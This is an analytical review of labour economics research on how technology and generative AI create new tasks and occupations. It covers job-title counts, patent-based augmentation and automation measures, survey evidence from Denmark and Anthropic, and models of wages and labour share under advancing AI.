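A new specialty usually starts small, so a method that assigns it an average number of workers from the start will overstate its size. For example, *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports, from the title-share data, that titles added in the 1930s accounted for 9.7% of labour in 1940. Autor and colleagues found only 2.6% of workers in such titles when they looked at what people had written on their 1940 census forms.

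The direct measure, by contrast, probably undercounts new work. It counts doubtful matches as old work. It also counts an electrician who fits solar panels as doing old work if they give their job only as "electrician".

No one has directly measured the share of today's workers who are in specialties added since 1940. If the title-share method overstates that share by the same proportion as it does for titles added since 1970, the true figure is about a third, not 60%. The overstatement may be smaller for titles that have had 70 years to gain workers, although some of those will have lost them again. The often-repeated claim that most Americans work in specialties added since 1940 is therefore much less well established than the claim that a substantial minority work in specialties added since 1970.

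The 22% gain from new tasks that Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo estimated from job titles has the same weakness.

Comparisons between decades are even less reliable. According to *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, titles added in the previous decade accounted for 26.7% of labour in 1950, 3.8% in 1990 and 11.4% in 2000. The 1950 figure partly reflects a reorganisation of the index. The Census Bureau also added few titles in 1990 and 2010, which Autor and colleagues attribute to its administrative priorities.

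### From the factory and office to the professions and services

New work has moved to different parts of the labour market. Between 1940 and 1980, it appeared in much the same occupations as existing work, including middle-paid production and clerical jobs. Autor and colleagues found that far less of it appeared in production, clerical work, construction and transport after 1980.

Among college graduates, new professional jobs made up for the whole decline in new middle-paid work. Among people without a college education, most of the replacement came from low-paid personal and health services, with a modest increase in professional jobs.

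This finding depends less on the title-share method, because workers' own descriptions show the same shift. More than four in ten people in new work had production or clerical jobs in 1950, while more than four in ten were professionals or managers in 2011–2023.

### Which inventions lead to new work

Autor and colleagues call an invention augmentation if it improves what an occupation produces, and automation if it takes over the work of producing it. Augmentation in this sense is about the product, so it does not cover every tool that helps a worker.

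They used the text of all US utility patents from 1920 to 2018 to tell the two apart. They used job titles in the Census index to represent an occupation's outputs, and task descriptions in the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* to represent its inputs. Software converted each text into a list of numbers, using similar numbers for words with related meanings, then measured how similar each patent was to each occupation. The researchers kept the closest 15% of matches in each decade and gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often.

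A 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails, for example, matched the outputs of personal appearance workers, so it counts as augmentation for them. A 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat matched the tasks of laundry and dry-cleaning workers, so it counts as automation. A patent can also be both, as with an invention for storing confidential information that augmented the work of computer scientists and automated that of billing clerks.

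The split is rough, since some titles name a machine or a task instead of a product. Occupations with many augmentation patents also tend to have many automation patents (the correlation is 0.74 after 1980), so the researchers had to compare occupations with different mixes of the two to separate their effects.

Automation patents predict new job titles on their own, but the relationship almost disappears once the analysis includes augmentation patents, which remain a strong predictor. Automation seemed to bring new work only because it tends to occur in the same places as augmentation.

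Growing demand could cause both the patents and the titles. If more people want solar power, inventors will patent solar equipment and installers will specialise, even if the patents contribute nothing to that specialisation. Autor and colleagues therefore used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier as an instrument, a source of variation in patenting that does not depend on current demand. A breakthrough is a patent that differs from those before it but resembles those after it. Breakthroughs in a field predict more patents there twenty years later, but heavy patenting does not predict later breakthroughs.

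The table gives the estimated effects, over a decade, of 10% more exposure to each kind of patent.

| Type of patent | New job titles | Employment in the occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | +2.0% | +0.36% |
| Automation | +0.4%, not distinguishable from zero | −0.42% |

Automation thus reduced employment in the occupations it affected, and the study found no sign that it created new work there to compensate. The evidence for the second finding is weaker than the table may suggest, because the margin of error on the 0.4% runs from about −1.5% to +2.3%. That estimate alone can't rule out an effect as large as that of augmentation, but the estimates without instruments are more precise and do rule it out. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that automation slowed the emergence of new work, but few of the paper's estimates support that.

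The researchers also checked whether the result might be circular, since new titles are part of the text used to identify augmentation patents. They removed the new titles before matching and got similar results.

The method compares occupations within the same decade, so it can miss new work that automation creates indirectly. Automating the work of billing clerks may create new work for computer scientists, which the method counts as an effect of augmentation. Automation may also make people richer, so that they spend more on tattoos and conferences, but an effect spread across the whole economy would not show up in the comparison. The finding is therefore that automation does not bring new work to the people whose tasks it takes over. It may still lead to new work elsewhere.

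AI exposure scores compare a technology with an occupation's tasks, as the automation measure does, but they include nothing like the augmentation measure. Two occupations with the same score could therefore have very different prospects of new work.

### How demand creates new work

New specialties can also appear when more people want what an occupation provides, even without an invention. Autor and colleagues tested this with two changes in demand that had little to do with technology in the affected occupations.

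The first was the growth of imports from China after 1990. Occupations that faced more of this competition gained fewer new titles than similar occupations, even after the researchers allowed for changes in employment. Exposure to the later imports did not predict new titles between 1970 and 1990, which makes it less likely that these occupations were already gaining fewer titles before the imports grew.

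The second was the changing age structure of the American population, which alters what households buy. A 10% increase in an occupation's exposure to this demand raised the rate of new titles by about 1.5% to 1.8% over a decade. This demand helps to explain new work among waiters, housekeepers and practical nurses, whose occupations had few augmentation patents. New titles in electrical engineering and computing followed patents much more closely.

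Government spending can have a similar effect. During the Second World War, the US government financed large factories in some counties but not in others. The 2026 paper by Autor and colleagues found no difference in new work between the two groups of counties in 1940. By 1950, the share of workers in new work was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with factories, and 0.61 points higher within manufacturing. Many of the people who benefited already lived there. Those who had lived in the factory counties in 1940 were 0.4 points more likely to be in new work ten years later, compared with an average of 5.7%. These effects are small, but the evidence is fairly convincing because the counties looked alike beforehand.

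### Who gets new work and what it pays

People with more education are more likely to do new work. Workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to be in new work than high school graduates in the same occupation, industry and county. Workers under 30, women, white workers and city residents were also more likely to be in it, but mostly by about one point or less.

People in new work earn about 15.6 log points more than others. (For small differences, a log point is close to 1%.) Nearly all of this gap arises because new work is more common in well-paid occupations and industries and among people who would earn more anyway. Autor and colleagues found a gap of 1.8 log points after accounting for these differences.

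The premium is larger for newer titles and for those linked to technology, such as wind turbine erector. The table shows pay in 2011–2023, in log points, relative to pay for titles that existed before 1970.

| When the title appeared | All new work | Linked to technology | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2000 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −1.3 |

Autor and colleagues think that new work pays more because few people have the expertise at first, and that the premium fades as others learn it. The wage pattern fits this explanation, but all the wages come from the same period, so the table does not follow any job as it aged. The newest titles may pay more than the older ones ever did. The researchers argue that this is unlikely because the premium falls with age in both groups of titles. That makes fading more plausible, but a general shift of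 new work towards better-paid specialties would produce the same pattern.

It is also unclear whether new work raises pay or attracts people who would earn more in any job. NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) finds that, among workers who could be traced from 1940 to 1950, those in new work in 1940 earned about 1% more in 1950 than similar workers, whether or not they were still in new work. The paper describes this as evidence of lasting expertise and not of selection. That is too strong, since the difference shrinks to 0.7% and is only marginally significant after accounting for earnings in 1940.

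### How demand for graduates changes as a technology ages

If expertise spreads, work that first goes to graduates should gradually open up to other people. *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2026) examines this for technologies instead of job titles. In its model, graduates have an advantage in learning new technologies, but this advantage shrinks as the technologies become standardised.

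They traced 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job advertisements. According to the NBER summary, 57% of the jobs associated with a technology require a degree when it first appears, compared with 34% after 80 years. The number of jobs associated with a technology peaks after about 35 years. The chart in that summary compares technologies of different ages in advertisements from 2011 to 2023, so here too some of the difference may come from comparing different technologies and not from ageing.

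The demand for graduates across the economy then depends on how many technologies are young. About 25 to 30 new technologies appeared each year before 1970, nearly 250 a year in the late 1980s, and about 100 a year by the mid-2000s. In the model of Hassan and colleagues, this surge raises graduates' wage advantage by 32% between 1980 and 2010, after which it begins to fall. This may explain part of the growth in demand for graduates that the task model of Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo does not account for.

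These results imply that a new technology may eventually create many jobs that displaced workers without degrees can do. But most of those jobs could arrive decades after the technology's first new jobs, and by then they may pay no more than other work.

### What new titles show about total employment

New work can grow while total employment rises, falls or stays the same. If a typist becomes a cybersecurity analyst, new work rises by one and total employment does not change. The same is true when an electrician starts to specialise in solar panels. If a workforce of 100 has 18 people in new work and 82 in old jobs, the share in new work is 18% whether the workforce began with 85 old jobs and grew by 15 or began with 120 and shrank by 20.

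Title counts record only additions, because the Census Bureau does not systematically remove titles that are no longer used. Autor and colleagues therefore warn that the index cannot measure the disappearance of work. The counts also do not show which employers create the jobs, since new tasks can arise in existing firms and new firms can hire people for familiar occupations.

Occupations that gain many new titles tend to grow faster, but rising demand could cause both the new titles and the growth. The employment effects of patents are better evidence, because they include losses as well as gains. They suggest that after 1980 automation reduced employment more than before and augmentation raised it less. Estimates without instrumental variables show this fairly clearly, but those with them are too imprecise to confirm it.

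Even these estimates compare occupations within the same industry, so adding them up does not give a net number of jobs for the country. Acemoglu and Restrepo's long-run net figures, in which reinstatement fell short of displacement after 1987, are therefore compatible with a large amount of new work. The latest edition of the index these studies use dates from 2018, so their counts omit job titles that generative AI has since brought into use.

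## Whether AI is creating new tasks, and whether people will do them

Surveys, job advertisements and résumés suggest that generative AI has created many new tasks within existing jobs, some extra work that nobody used to think worth doing, and few new occupations. People do these tasks today, but that may not last if AI learns new tasks as quickly as people do.

### New tasks inside existing jobs

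The most detailed evidence comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, studied 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. They invited 115,000 workers to take a survey in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and received about 25,000 complete responses each time. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations. In the 2024 survey, they asked whether chatbots had led to new work and invited workers to describe it.

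In workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of them. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them or trained staff to use them, the figure was 17% or 18%. More people also use chatbots in those workplaces, so the gap is wider across all workers. Without any employer initiative, 41% of workers had tried a chatbot at work, and 8% of them had new tasks, or about 3% of all workers. Where employers encouraged use, 76% had tried one, which would put the share of all workers with new tasks at around 13%. Both figures apply only to highly exposed occupations.

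Humlum and Vestergaard sorted the new AI-related tasks into broad kinds. The rounded shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Kind of task | Share of new AI-related tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Producing content, ideas and data insights | 42% | A marketer prompts a chatbot for product descriptions |
| Reviewing AI output, ethics and compliance | 35% | A teacher looks for homework that AI wrote |
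| Fitting AI into the workplace | 26% | A lawyer drafts the organisation's rules on using AI |

Only some of these are new tasks in the task model's sense. The marketer is arguably doing an old task with a new tool. The teacher's task is new, but it only restores an assurance that schools had before, so it takes up labour without adding to output. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new workloads because of AI. Drafting rules and setting up tools are clearer cases of new tasks in which people have the advantage. But much of that work could end once the tools are in place, and Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that there is so much of it because adoption is at an early stage.

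The new tasks did not lead to more paid work. Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By December 2024, the average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. The same was true of users who had taken on new AI-related tasks. Employment and wage bills at workplaces that encouraged chatbots also did not change relative to other workplaces. The new tasks therefore seem to have replaced other activities within the same working week.

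Humlum and Vestergaard say that the new tasks support the theory that technology can reinstate demand for labour. Their survey supports the first step of that theory, that new tasks appear, but does not show that demand for labour rose. New tasks may have offset displacement, or both may have been too small to matter. Comparing users with non-users would also miss any effect that the two groups shared, and the data end before AI agents, which carry out long pieces of work on their own, became common.

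### Work that was not worth doing before

AI can also make it worthwhile to do work that used to take too much effort. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. They used Claude in 59% of their work, so roughly 16% of all their work was extra. Examples include data dashboards, documentation, additional testing and experiments that would have taken too long by hand. In Anthropic's usage records, 8.6% of tasks in its coding tool were fixes for "papercuts", small annoyances that staff would normally leave alone.

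The 27% is a loose estimate. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered five answers, each covering 20 percentage points. Someone who thought none of the work was extra had to choose "0–20%", the same answer as someone who thought nearly a fifth of it was. If Anthropic used the midpoint of each range, no answer could count as less than 10%. The respondents were also judging their employer's product, and they had early access to it.

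Extra work of this kind is usually worth less than the time it would once have taken. Suppose a dashboard used to take ten hours to build and now takes one. If the engineer was right not to build it before and is right to build it now, it is worth at least one hour of work but less than ten. Counting it as nine hours saved therefore exaggerates the gain. For this reason, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked about speed and value separately in its survey of AI use.

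Some of the work was new only to the person doing it. Engineers who normally work on servers told Anthropic that they now build user interfaces, and security staff use Claude to analyse unfamiliar code. If a specialist would otherwise have built the interface, the task has moved from one worker to another and is not new to the economy.

### New occupations

Employers increasingly put "AI" in job titles. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, groups similar job ads under standard titles. It counts a standard title as "AI-touched" if at least five of its ads in a quarter mention AI in the title the employer wrote. The number of AI-touched titles in the US fell from 264 in early 2022 to 159 a year later, then rose to 822 in early 2026, or 8.3% of all titles. In Germany it reached 288, or 4.2%.

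These figures count each job title once, whether it has five such advertisements or five thousand. Many of the titles are new labels for old jobs, such as "Physical Therapist (AI Documentation)". The roles that look newest involve producing training data for AI models, advising firms on adopting AI, and teaching people to use it. Mentions of AI in the body of an advertisement are even weaker evidence. AI appeared in 4.2% of Indeed's advertisements in December 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Coming for Your Job Title*, but Axios's *The labor market's surprising bright spot* (2026) reports that about a quarter of such mentions are performative, as when a company calls itself "AI-first".

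Résumés show what workers say they do, regardless of job title. Nordfors (2026), in *NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis*, searched 8.2 million US résumés from August 2022 to January 2026 for signs of a new AI occupation. Under this method, an occupation must have a vocabulary whose terms tend to appear together and a group of people whose skills are more alike than those of other technology workers.

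| Group | Links between terms, relative to technology terms in general | Links between people, relative to technology workers in general |
|---|---|---|
| Web development | 2.21 | 1.12 |
| AI | 2.09 | 0.94 |

Web development passed both tests, but AI passed only the first. AI's vocabulary came together abruptly, as the number of linked pairs among 22 core terms rose from 39 in December 2023 to 89 in January 2024. But the people who used those terms had no more in common with each other than other technology workers did. Nordfors concludes that AI is spreading through existing careers and has not formed a separate occupation.

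That conclusion is plausible, but the test for people is hard to pass. Only one of the seven groups, web development, passed it, and the results for several established specialties, including cloud engineering, were inconclusive. The upper end of the margin of error for AI was 0.998, barely below 1, which would mean no difference.

A test of AI workers as a whole can also miss small specialties. *Noise is Signal* (2026) looks for small clusters of similar job advertisements and rates AI safety and alignment research as an emerging occupation, but not AI tutoring or AI content moderation. The safety cluster contains 87 advertisements, far too few to matter for national employment. Brookings, a US think tank, points out that studies of AI and labour demand mostly follow existing occupations. New ones could therefore still be growing unnoticed.

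### The prompt engineer

Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions that get good answers from a chatbot, looked for a while like the first new occupation of generative AI. In *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing*, Fore (2025) recalls that the job promised $200,000 a year with no coding, and describes the job title as already obsolete by May 2025. According to Korn Ferry's *The Hottest Job of the Year Goes Cold*, prompt engineer ranked second from bottom when Microsoft asked 31,000 workers in 31 countries which roles their companies might add in the next 12 to 18 months.

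Probably few people ever held the job of prompt engineer, so calling it "obsolete" may be misleading. Many people called themselves prompt engineers on LinkedIn in 2023, but an Indeed economist told TechSpot that employers had rarely used the title. They usually made the work part of other roles, such as machine learning engineer.

Other jobs therefore absorbed most of the work. Automation probably contributed too, since Fore attributes the job title's decline to AI improving faster than people expected, but none of these accounts measures how much prompt writing the models made unnecessary. The task has survived, and Danish marketers list it among their new duties. But the prospect of a well-paid specialty disappeared, because prompting was easy to pick up and the expertise soon stopped being scarce.

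### The argument from history

Many economists expect new tasks to keep people in work because they have done so before. The argument rests on three premises:

1. Technology has repeatedly created new tasks.
2. People had the advantage over machines in those tasks.
3. People will also have the advantage in the new tasks still to come.

The historical counts of new work support the first premise well. Labour's share of income has both risen and fallen, and the range of human work has widened. Autor and colleagues say that, without new tasks, the task model would predict a mostly falling labour share and a narrowing range of work.

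An older version of the argument doesn't rely on new tasks. In 1891 the economist David Schloss ridiculed the idea that there is only a fixed amount of work to do. According to this argument, people always want more goods, so higher productivity will always lead to more work. Autor and colleagues reply that labour demand keeps pace with productivity only if the labour share is constant, and the US share has fallen by about a tenth since the early 2000s. People's unlimited wants guarantee demand for output, but machines could produce that output instead of workers.

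The counts support the second premise less than they appear to, because occupation lists record only the work that people do. Choosing which advertisement to show each visitor to a website is a new task, but software has done nearly all of it, so it has added few job titles to those lists. The counts are evidence that people had the advantage in many new tasks, but they can't be used to work out what proportion of new tasks that was.

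The third premise depends on why people had the advantage in new work. Until recently, engineers had to understand a task well before they could build a machine for it, whereas people could learn it through instruction and practice. New work therefore went to people first, and it paid a premium while few of them had the expertise. If an AI system can learn the task just as quickly, people lose their head start and the expertise is no longer scarce.

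The line of tasks in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model shows how much the head start matters. Suppose that σ is 1, so that the labour share equals labour's part of the line. If firms automate every new task after the same number of years, then in the long run:

Labour share = new tasks per year, as a share of the line × years before firms automate them

If new tasks make up 1% of the line each year and people keep each one for 60 years, the labour share is 60%. If people keep them for only six years, the share falls to 6%, unless new tasks appear ten times as fast. If AI can do each new task from the start, and more cheaply than people can, creating more tasks does not raise the labour share.

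Nobody has measured this delay for AI, but Anthropic's records give a hint. Its engineers said that they mostly kept design and planning for themselves, yet those activities rose from 1% to 10% of the use of its coding tool within six months. Staff called the boundary of what they delegate a "moving target", though more than half still said that they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. These findings cover one unusual company and the models of mid-2025, which newer ones have since surpassed.

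Cost can keep a new task with people for a while even when AI could learn it. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models a firm that pays once to develop an AI system and spreads that cost over every use, but pays for each person's skill separately. Suppose it costs $100,000 to adapt a system to a new task and $2 each time to run it, while a person charges $50 each time. The system becomes cheaper after about 2,100 uses. A small specialty would therefore stay with people until it grew enough to be worth automating. Cost protects people's work less if a general-purpose model can do the new task with little or no adaptation.

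### What happens if AI can do the new tasks too

Economists have modelled the third premise in different ways, and their conclusions follow closely from what they assume about new tasks.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 paper, *The Race between Man and Machine*, assumes that people have the advantage in the newest tasks and that capital can take them over only after further research. Researchers invent either automation or new tasks, whichever is more profitable. Automation makes labour cheaper relative to capital, which makes further automation less profitable and new tasks more profitable. Automation and new tasks can then advance at the same rate, with a stable labour share. But if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, firms automate everything. The stable labour share also depends on people's advantage in new tasks, which AI might remove.

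In Daniel Susskind's account of "task encroachment", there is no such recovery. As Autor and colleagues summarise it, capital takes over more and more tasks, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Wages fall towards the cost of the capital that could do the same work, and that cost also keeps falling, possibly below what a person needs to live on. The account assumes that capital can keep taking over tasks and that new tasks for people do not make up for the loss.

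Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any work a person can), rank tasks by complexity and assume that simpler tasks are automated before more complex ones. The outcome depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises the scenarios.

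| Scenario | Complexity of human tasks | Full automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No upper limit | Never | Can keep growing, but may fall if automation is too fast |
| Baseline AGI | Upper limit | Within 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Upper limit, with fewer very complex tasks | Within 5 years | Collapse sooner |

The dates are inputs to the model. Korinek and Suh took them from a guess of 5 to 20 years that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made in May 2023. The more informative result is that wages collapse if the complexity of tasks has a limit, however much people save and invest. New tasks would prevent this only if they kept raising the limit faster than AI advanced.

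Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that a finite amount of computing power can do any kind of valuable work, including new tasks, and that computing power grows without limit. Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and "supplementary" if it can. Energy, logistics and science are probably bottleneck work, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. In the long run, AI can do all the bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

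People still earn wages in this economy because their work saves compute:

Highest possible wage = value of a unit of compute × units of compute needed to replace the worker

Suppose a unit of compute produces $5,000 of output a year and replacing a worker takes ten units. No employer will then pay a worker more than $50,000 a year. With 100 workers and 1,000 units of compute, annual output is $10 million, and workers receive half of it. When compute reaches 9,000 units, output is $50 million. The workers still earn $50,000 each, but their combined wages are now a tenth of output. As compute keeps growing, labour's share of output approaches zero, even though wages don't fall.

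Restrepo finds that average wages end up higher than before AGI, which seems to contradict the collapse in Korinek and Suh's scenarios. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation. Today's workers already benefit from machines that do part of the work, so their wages could fall on the way to full automation. Restrepo also assumes competitive markets, and Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies might gain enough political power to change how income is distributed.

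### Comparative advantage while compute is scarce

One reply is that people will have work even if AI is better at everything. Compute that processes invoices cannot design drugs at the same time, so it makes sense to leave some tasks to people. This is David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which explains why a country can gain from trade even if its partner produces everything more efficiently.

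Restrepo agrees that people would still have useful work, but denies that any bottleneck tasks would be left to them because of comparative advantage. If compute did half of these tasks and people did the other half, people's output would hold back growth as compute expanded, so it would become worthwhile to use compute in both halves. People could keep working alongside the machines, but the cost of compute would determine their wage.

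The reply is therefore a stronger argument that people will have work than that the work will pay well. Wages could stop growing while the economy continued to expand. They would fall for workers whose tasks AI learned to do more efficiently than other work, because replacing those workers would then take less compute. The principle also doesn't guarantee that wages will stay above the cost of living.

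Thompson and colleagues give reasons to think that compute could stay scarce for a long time. Improvements in processor performance per dollar slowed from 48% a year in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. They also cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than AI for many computer vision tasks for decades, even if automation costs halved every year. But that estimate covers a narrow kind of AI, and by their own figures, better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Slow progress in chips alone is therefore not a safe reason to expect compute to stay scarce.

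### Tasks that people want a person to do

Some work is valuable because a person does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where spectators care about human struggle and achievement. Compute could not replace an athlete for these spectators, so Restrepo's limit on wages would not apply.

Restrepo doubts that much work is like this. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI system matched the best in the world and was available at any hour, and whether parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked "the human touch". The argument is persuasive where people mainly want a result, as in medicine, but less so for sport or live music, where the performer is part of what the audience pays for.

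The effect on wages depends on how much people spend on such work as they get richer. If they always spent a fifth of their income on it and all the money went to workers, the labour share could not fall below 20%, and pay would grow with the economy. If spending on it grew more slowly than income, pay could still rise while the labour share approached zero. In the economics newsletter empiricrafting, one host discussing Restrepo's paper gave a 71% chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, while the other would not commit to a view.

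Thompson and colleagues note that people change what they buy as they grow richer, spending more on healthcare, entertainment and education, and that Restrepo's model leaves this out. But high spending doesn't necessarily support many jobs, since millions of people can watch the same athlete. Thompson and colleagues also suggest that some people will want to work for its own sake. That could keep employment up, though people who enjoy the work may accept low pay for it.

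### Liability and trust

Firms may also keep people in a task because mistakes by AI are expensive. In the model of Banerjee and colleagues, the cost of using AI includes its price and the costs of unreliability, rule breaches and damage to the firm's reputation. Suppose AI handles a case for $5 but adds $50 in expected losses, while a person costs $40 and adds $5. The person is cheaper, at $45 against $55. If AI improves and its expected losses fall to $30, its total cost falls to $35 and the firm will switch. A law that requires a minimum share of human work would still keep people in the task.

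A law that requires a human signature creates jobs, but not necessarily well-paid ones. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, argue that adding tasks to an occupation raises its pay only if the tasks demand more expertise, and can lower it if they don't. A doctor who must catch errors that AI missed needs scarce knowledge, but someone who just clicks "approve" doesn't. Licensing can keep pay high by limiting who may do the work. The number of jobs depends partly on how many AI systems one person may supervise.

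### Designing AI that creates tasks for people

In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue that AI need not develop in a way that replaces people. They call for tools that help workers do more expert tasks, such as software that helps a nurse or an electrician handle harder cases. Their proposals include taxing labour and equipment more equally and funding research into AI that complements workers.

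This is the reply with the best prospects for wages as well as employment, provided that the new tasks require real expertise from workers. If the tool supplies all the expertise, more people can do the job, and pay may fall even as employment rises. The benefits last only as long as people keep doing the new tasks. Better design can create more of these tasks, but they may later be automated. For example, a tool that helps an electrician diagnose a fault may produce the data that lets another company automate the diagnosis.

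Governments could try to lengthen the delay by slowing automation directly. Korinek and Suh find that this could bring workers significant gains in an AGI scenario, but that the economy would give up a growing share of output. Without the slowdown, the extra output would in principle be large enough to compensate workers for lower wages, but they would then depend on transfers or on owning capital.

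## Why automating part of a job can raise or lower the value of the rest

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. He said this 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, notes that Amodei had earlier said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar work.

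Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours on each case and AI takes over nine of those hours. The lawyer can now handle ten cases in the time one used to take. If the firm finds ten times as many cases, it can keep all its lawyers. If the number of cases stays the same, it needs only one lawyer in ten. The lawyers could instead spend the full ten hours on the part of each case that AI can't do, and the firm could keep them all if clients would pay enough for the better service.

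Amodei acknowledged that companies can choose to do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the same resources, which takes creativity. According to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic CEO：AI会让你效率翻倍，但总会取代你的工作*, he also expects AI to replace entry-level white-collar jobs entirely as automation approaches 100%.

If AI automates nine tenths of a job, the value of the remaining tenth depends on customer demand and on how the job's tasks fit together, neither of which exposure scores measure.

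### When the qualities of tasks multiply

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs in which one badly done task spoils the value of the others. The idea comes from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Output is the product of the quality of every task:

Output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks in a job, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. The firm can rent a machine to do a task at a fixed quality, θ, which leaves the worker more time for the other tasks.

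Suppose a job has three tasks, the quality of each task equals the share of the day spent on it, and output is the product of the three qualities. A worker who does all three spends a third of the day on each, so output is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/27. Now suppose a machine can do any of the tasks at the worker's quality of 1/3.

| Tasks done by machine | Worker's time on each remaining task | Output | Compared with the start |
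|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/27 | 1 |
| One | 1/2 | 1/12 | 2.25 times |
| Two | 1 | 1/9 | 3 times |
| Three | – | 1/27 | 1 |

If AI can do one of the three tasks, the job's exposure score is one third. In the model, output then rises to 2.25 times its original level, because each of the two remaining tasks gets 1.5 times as much attention and the gains multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25). Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Reading the score as a share of working time would suggest only that each worker can produce 1.5 times as much, or that the firm needs a third fewer workers.

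The machine doesn't have to match the worker for output to rise. If a machine takes over k of n tasks, output rises when

θ ÷ worker's earlier quality > ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

When a machine takes over one of three tasks, the right-hand side is (2/3)², or 4/9. The machine is therefore good enough if it does the task a little under half as well as the worker did, because the worker's extra care on the other two tasks makes up for the difference. A worse machine lowers output even though it frees just as much of the worker's time.

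The figure of 2.25 depends on some generous assumptions. Quality must rise in proportion to time, so a lawyer who spends twice as long on a strategy must produce one twice as good. In many jobs, extra time soon stops improving the work much. The worker must also be free to use the time as the job requires, and customers must value the result.

*Automation Enables Specialization* provides some direct evidence that people redirect their effort when a machine takes over a task. It reports a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan purchases and collect payment. Cashiers who scanned faster took longer over payments, which suggests that effort on one task made the other harder. When the researchers automated one of the tasks, cashiers put more effort into the other and became more productive. The experiment supports the first step of the focus mechanism, but it doesn't show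 that the qualities of tasks multiply.

Radiology is a popular example of a job that has survived partial automation. Geoffrey Hinton said ten years ago that people should stop training as radiologists. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, there are now more than 500 approved AI products for medical imaging, and demand for radiologists has risen. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against patients' histories, decide how urgent a case is and sign the reports. But an ageing population has also increased the need for scans, so it is unclear from this history how much of the rise in demand comes from radiologists having more time for their other tasks.

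### Why firms may automate several tasks at once

Gans and Goldfarb draw three results from the model. The first is that automating one task changes how much the firm gains from automating another. Suppose a machine can do each task in the three-task job at a quality of 1/2. Automating one task raises output from 0.037 to 0.125, a gain of 0.088. Automating a second raises it to 0.25, a gain of 0.125. The firm gains more from automating the second task once a machine does the first, and researchers can't see this if they rate each task separately.

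Second, adoption can come in jumps even if the technology improves smoothly. Suppose renting a machine costs 0.1 units of output per task. At a quality of 1/2, automating one task loses money, because the gain is only 0.088. Automating two tasks is profitable, because the gain is 0.213 and the cost is 0.2. As the machine's quality gradually rises, the firm automates nothing until quality reaches about 0.49, then automates two tasks together. So if exposed jobs hardly change for a while, that is weak evidence that they will stay the same.

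The third result is that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. In the original example, with a machine quality of 1/3, automating one task adds about 0.046 to output. There is a gain to share only if the machine costs less than that, and workers benefit only if the employer passes some of the gain on in wages. The number of people in the job also depends on how much more customers buy, since a firm may need fewer workers if each produces 2.25 times as much.

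### When a machine can do the last task

The worker's position changes once a machine can do the last task left to humans. Suppose machines already do two of the three tasks and the worker spends the whole day on the third, at a quality of 1. The table compares keeping the worker with using a machine of the same quality for all three tasks.

| Machine's quality in each task | Output with the worker | Output without the worker | What the worker adds |
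|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 2/3 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Better machines at first make the worker more valuable, because they improve the other tasks, and the value of the worker's task is multiplied by the quality of those tasks. Once machine quality passes 2/3, the machine's ability to do the worker's own task matters more, and the worker's contribution falls, eventually to zero. The firm would pay the worker at most this contribution plus the rent it saves by not using a third machine.

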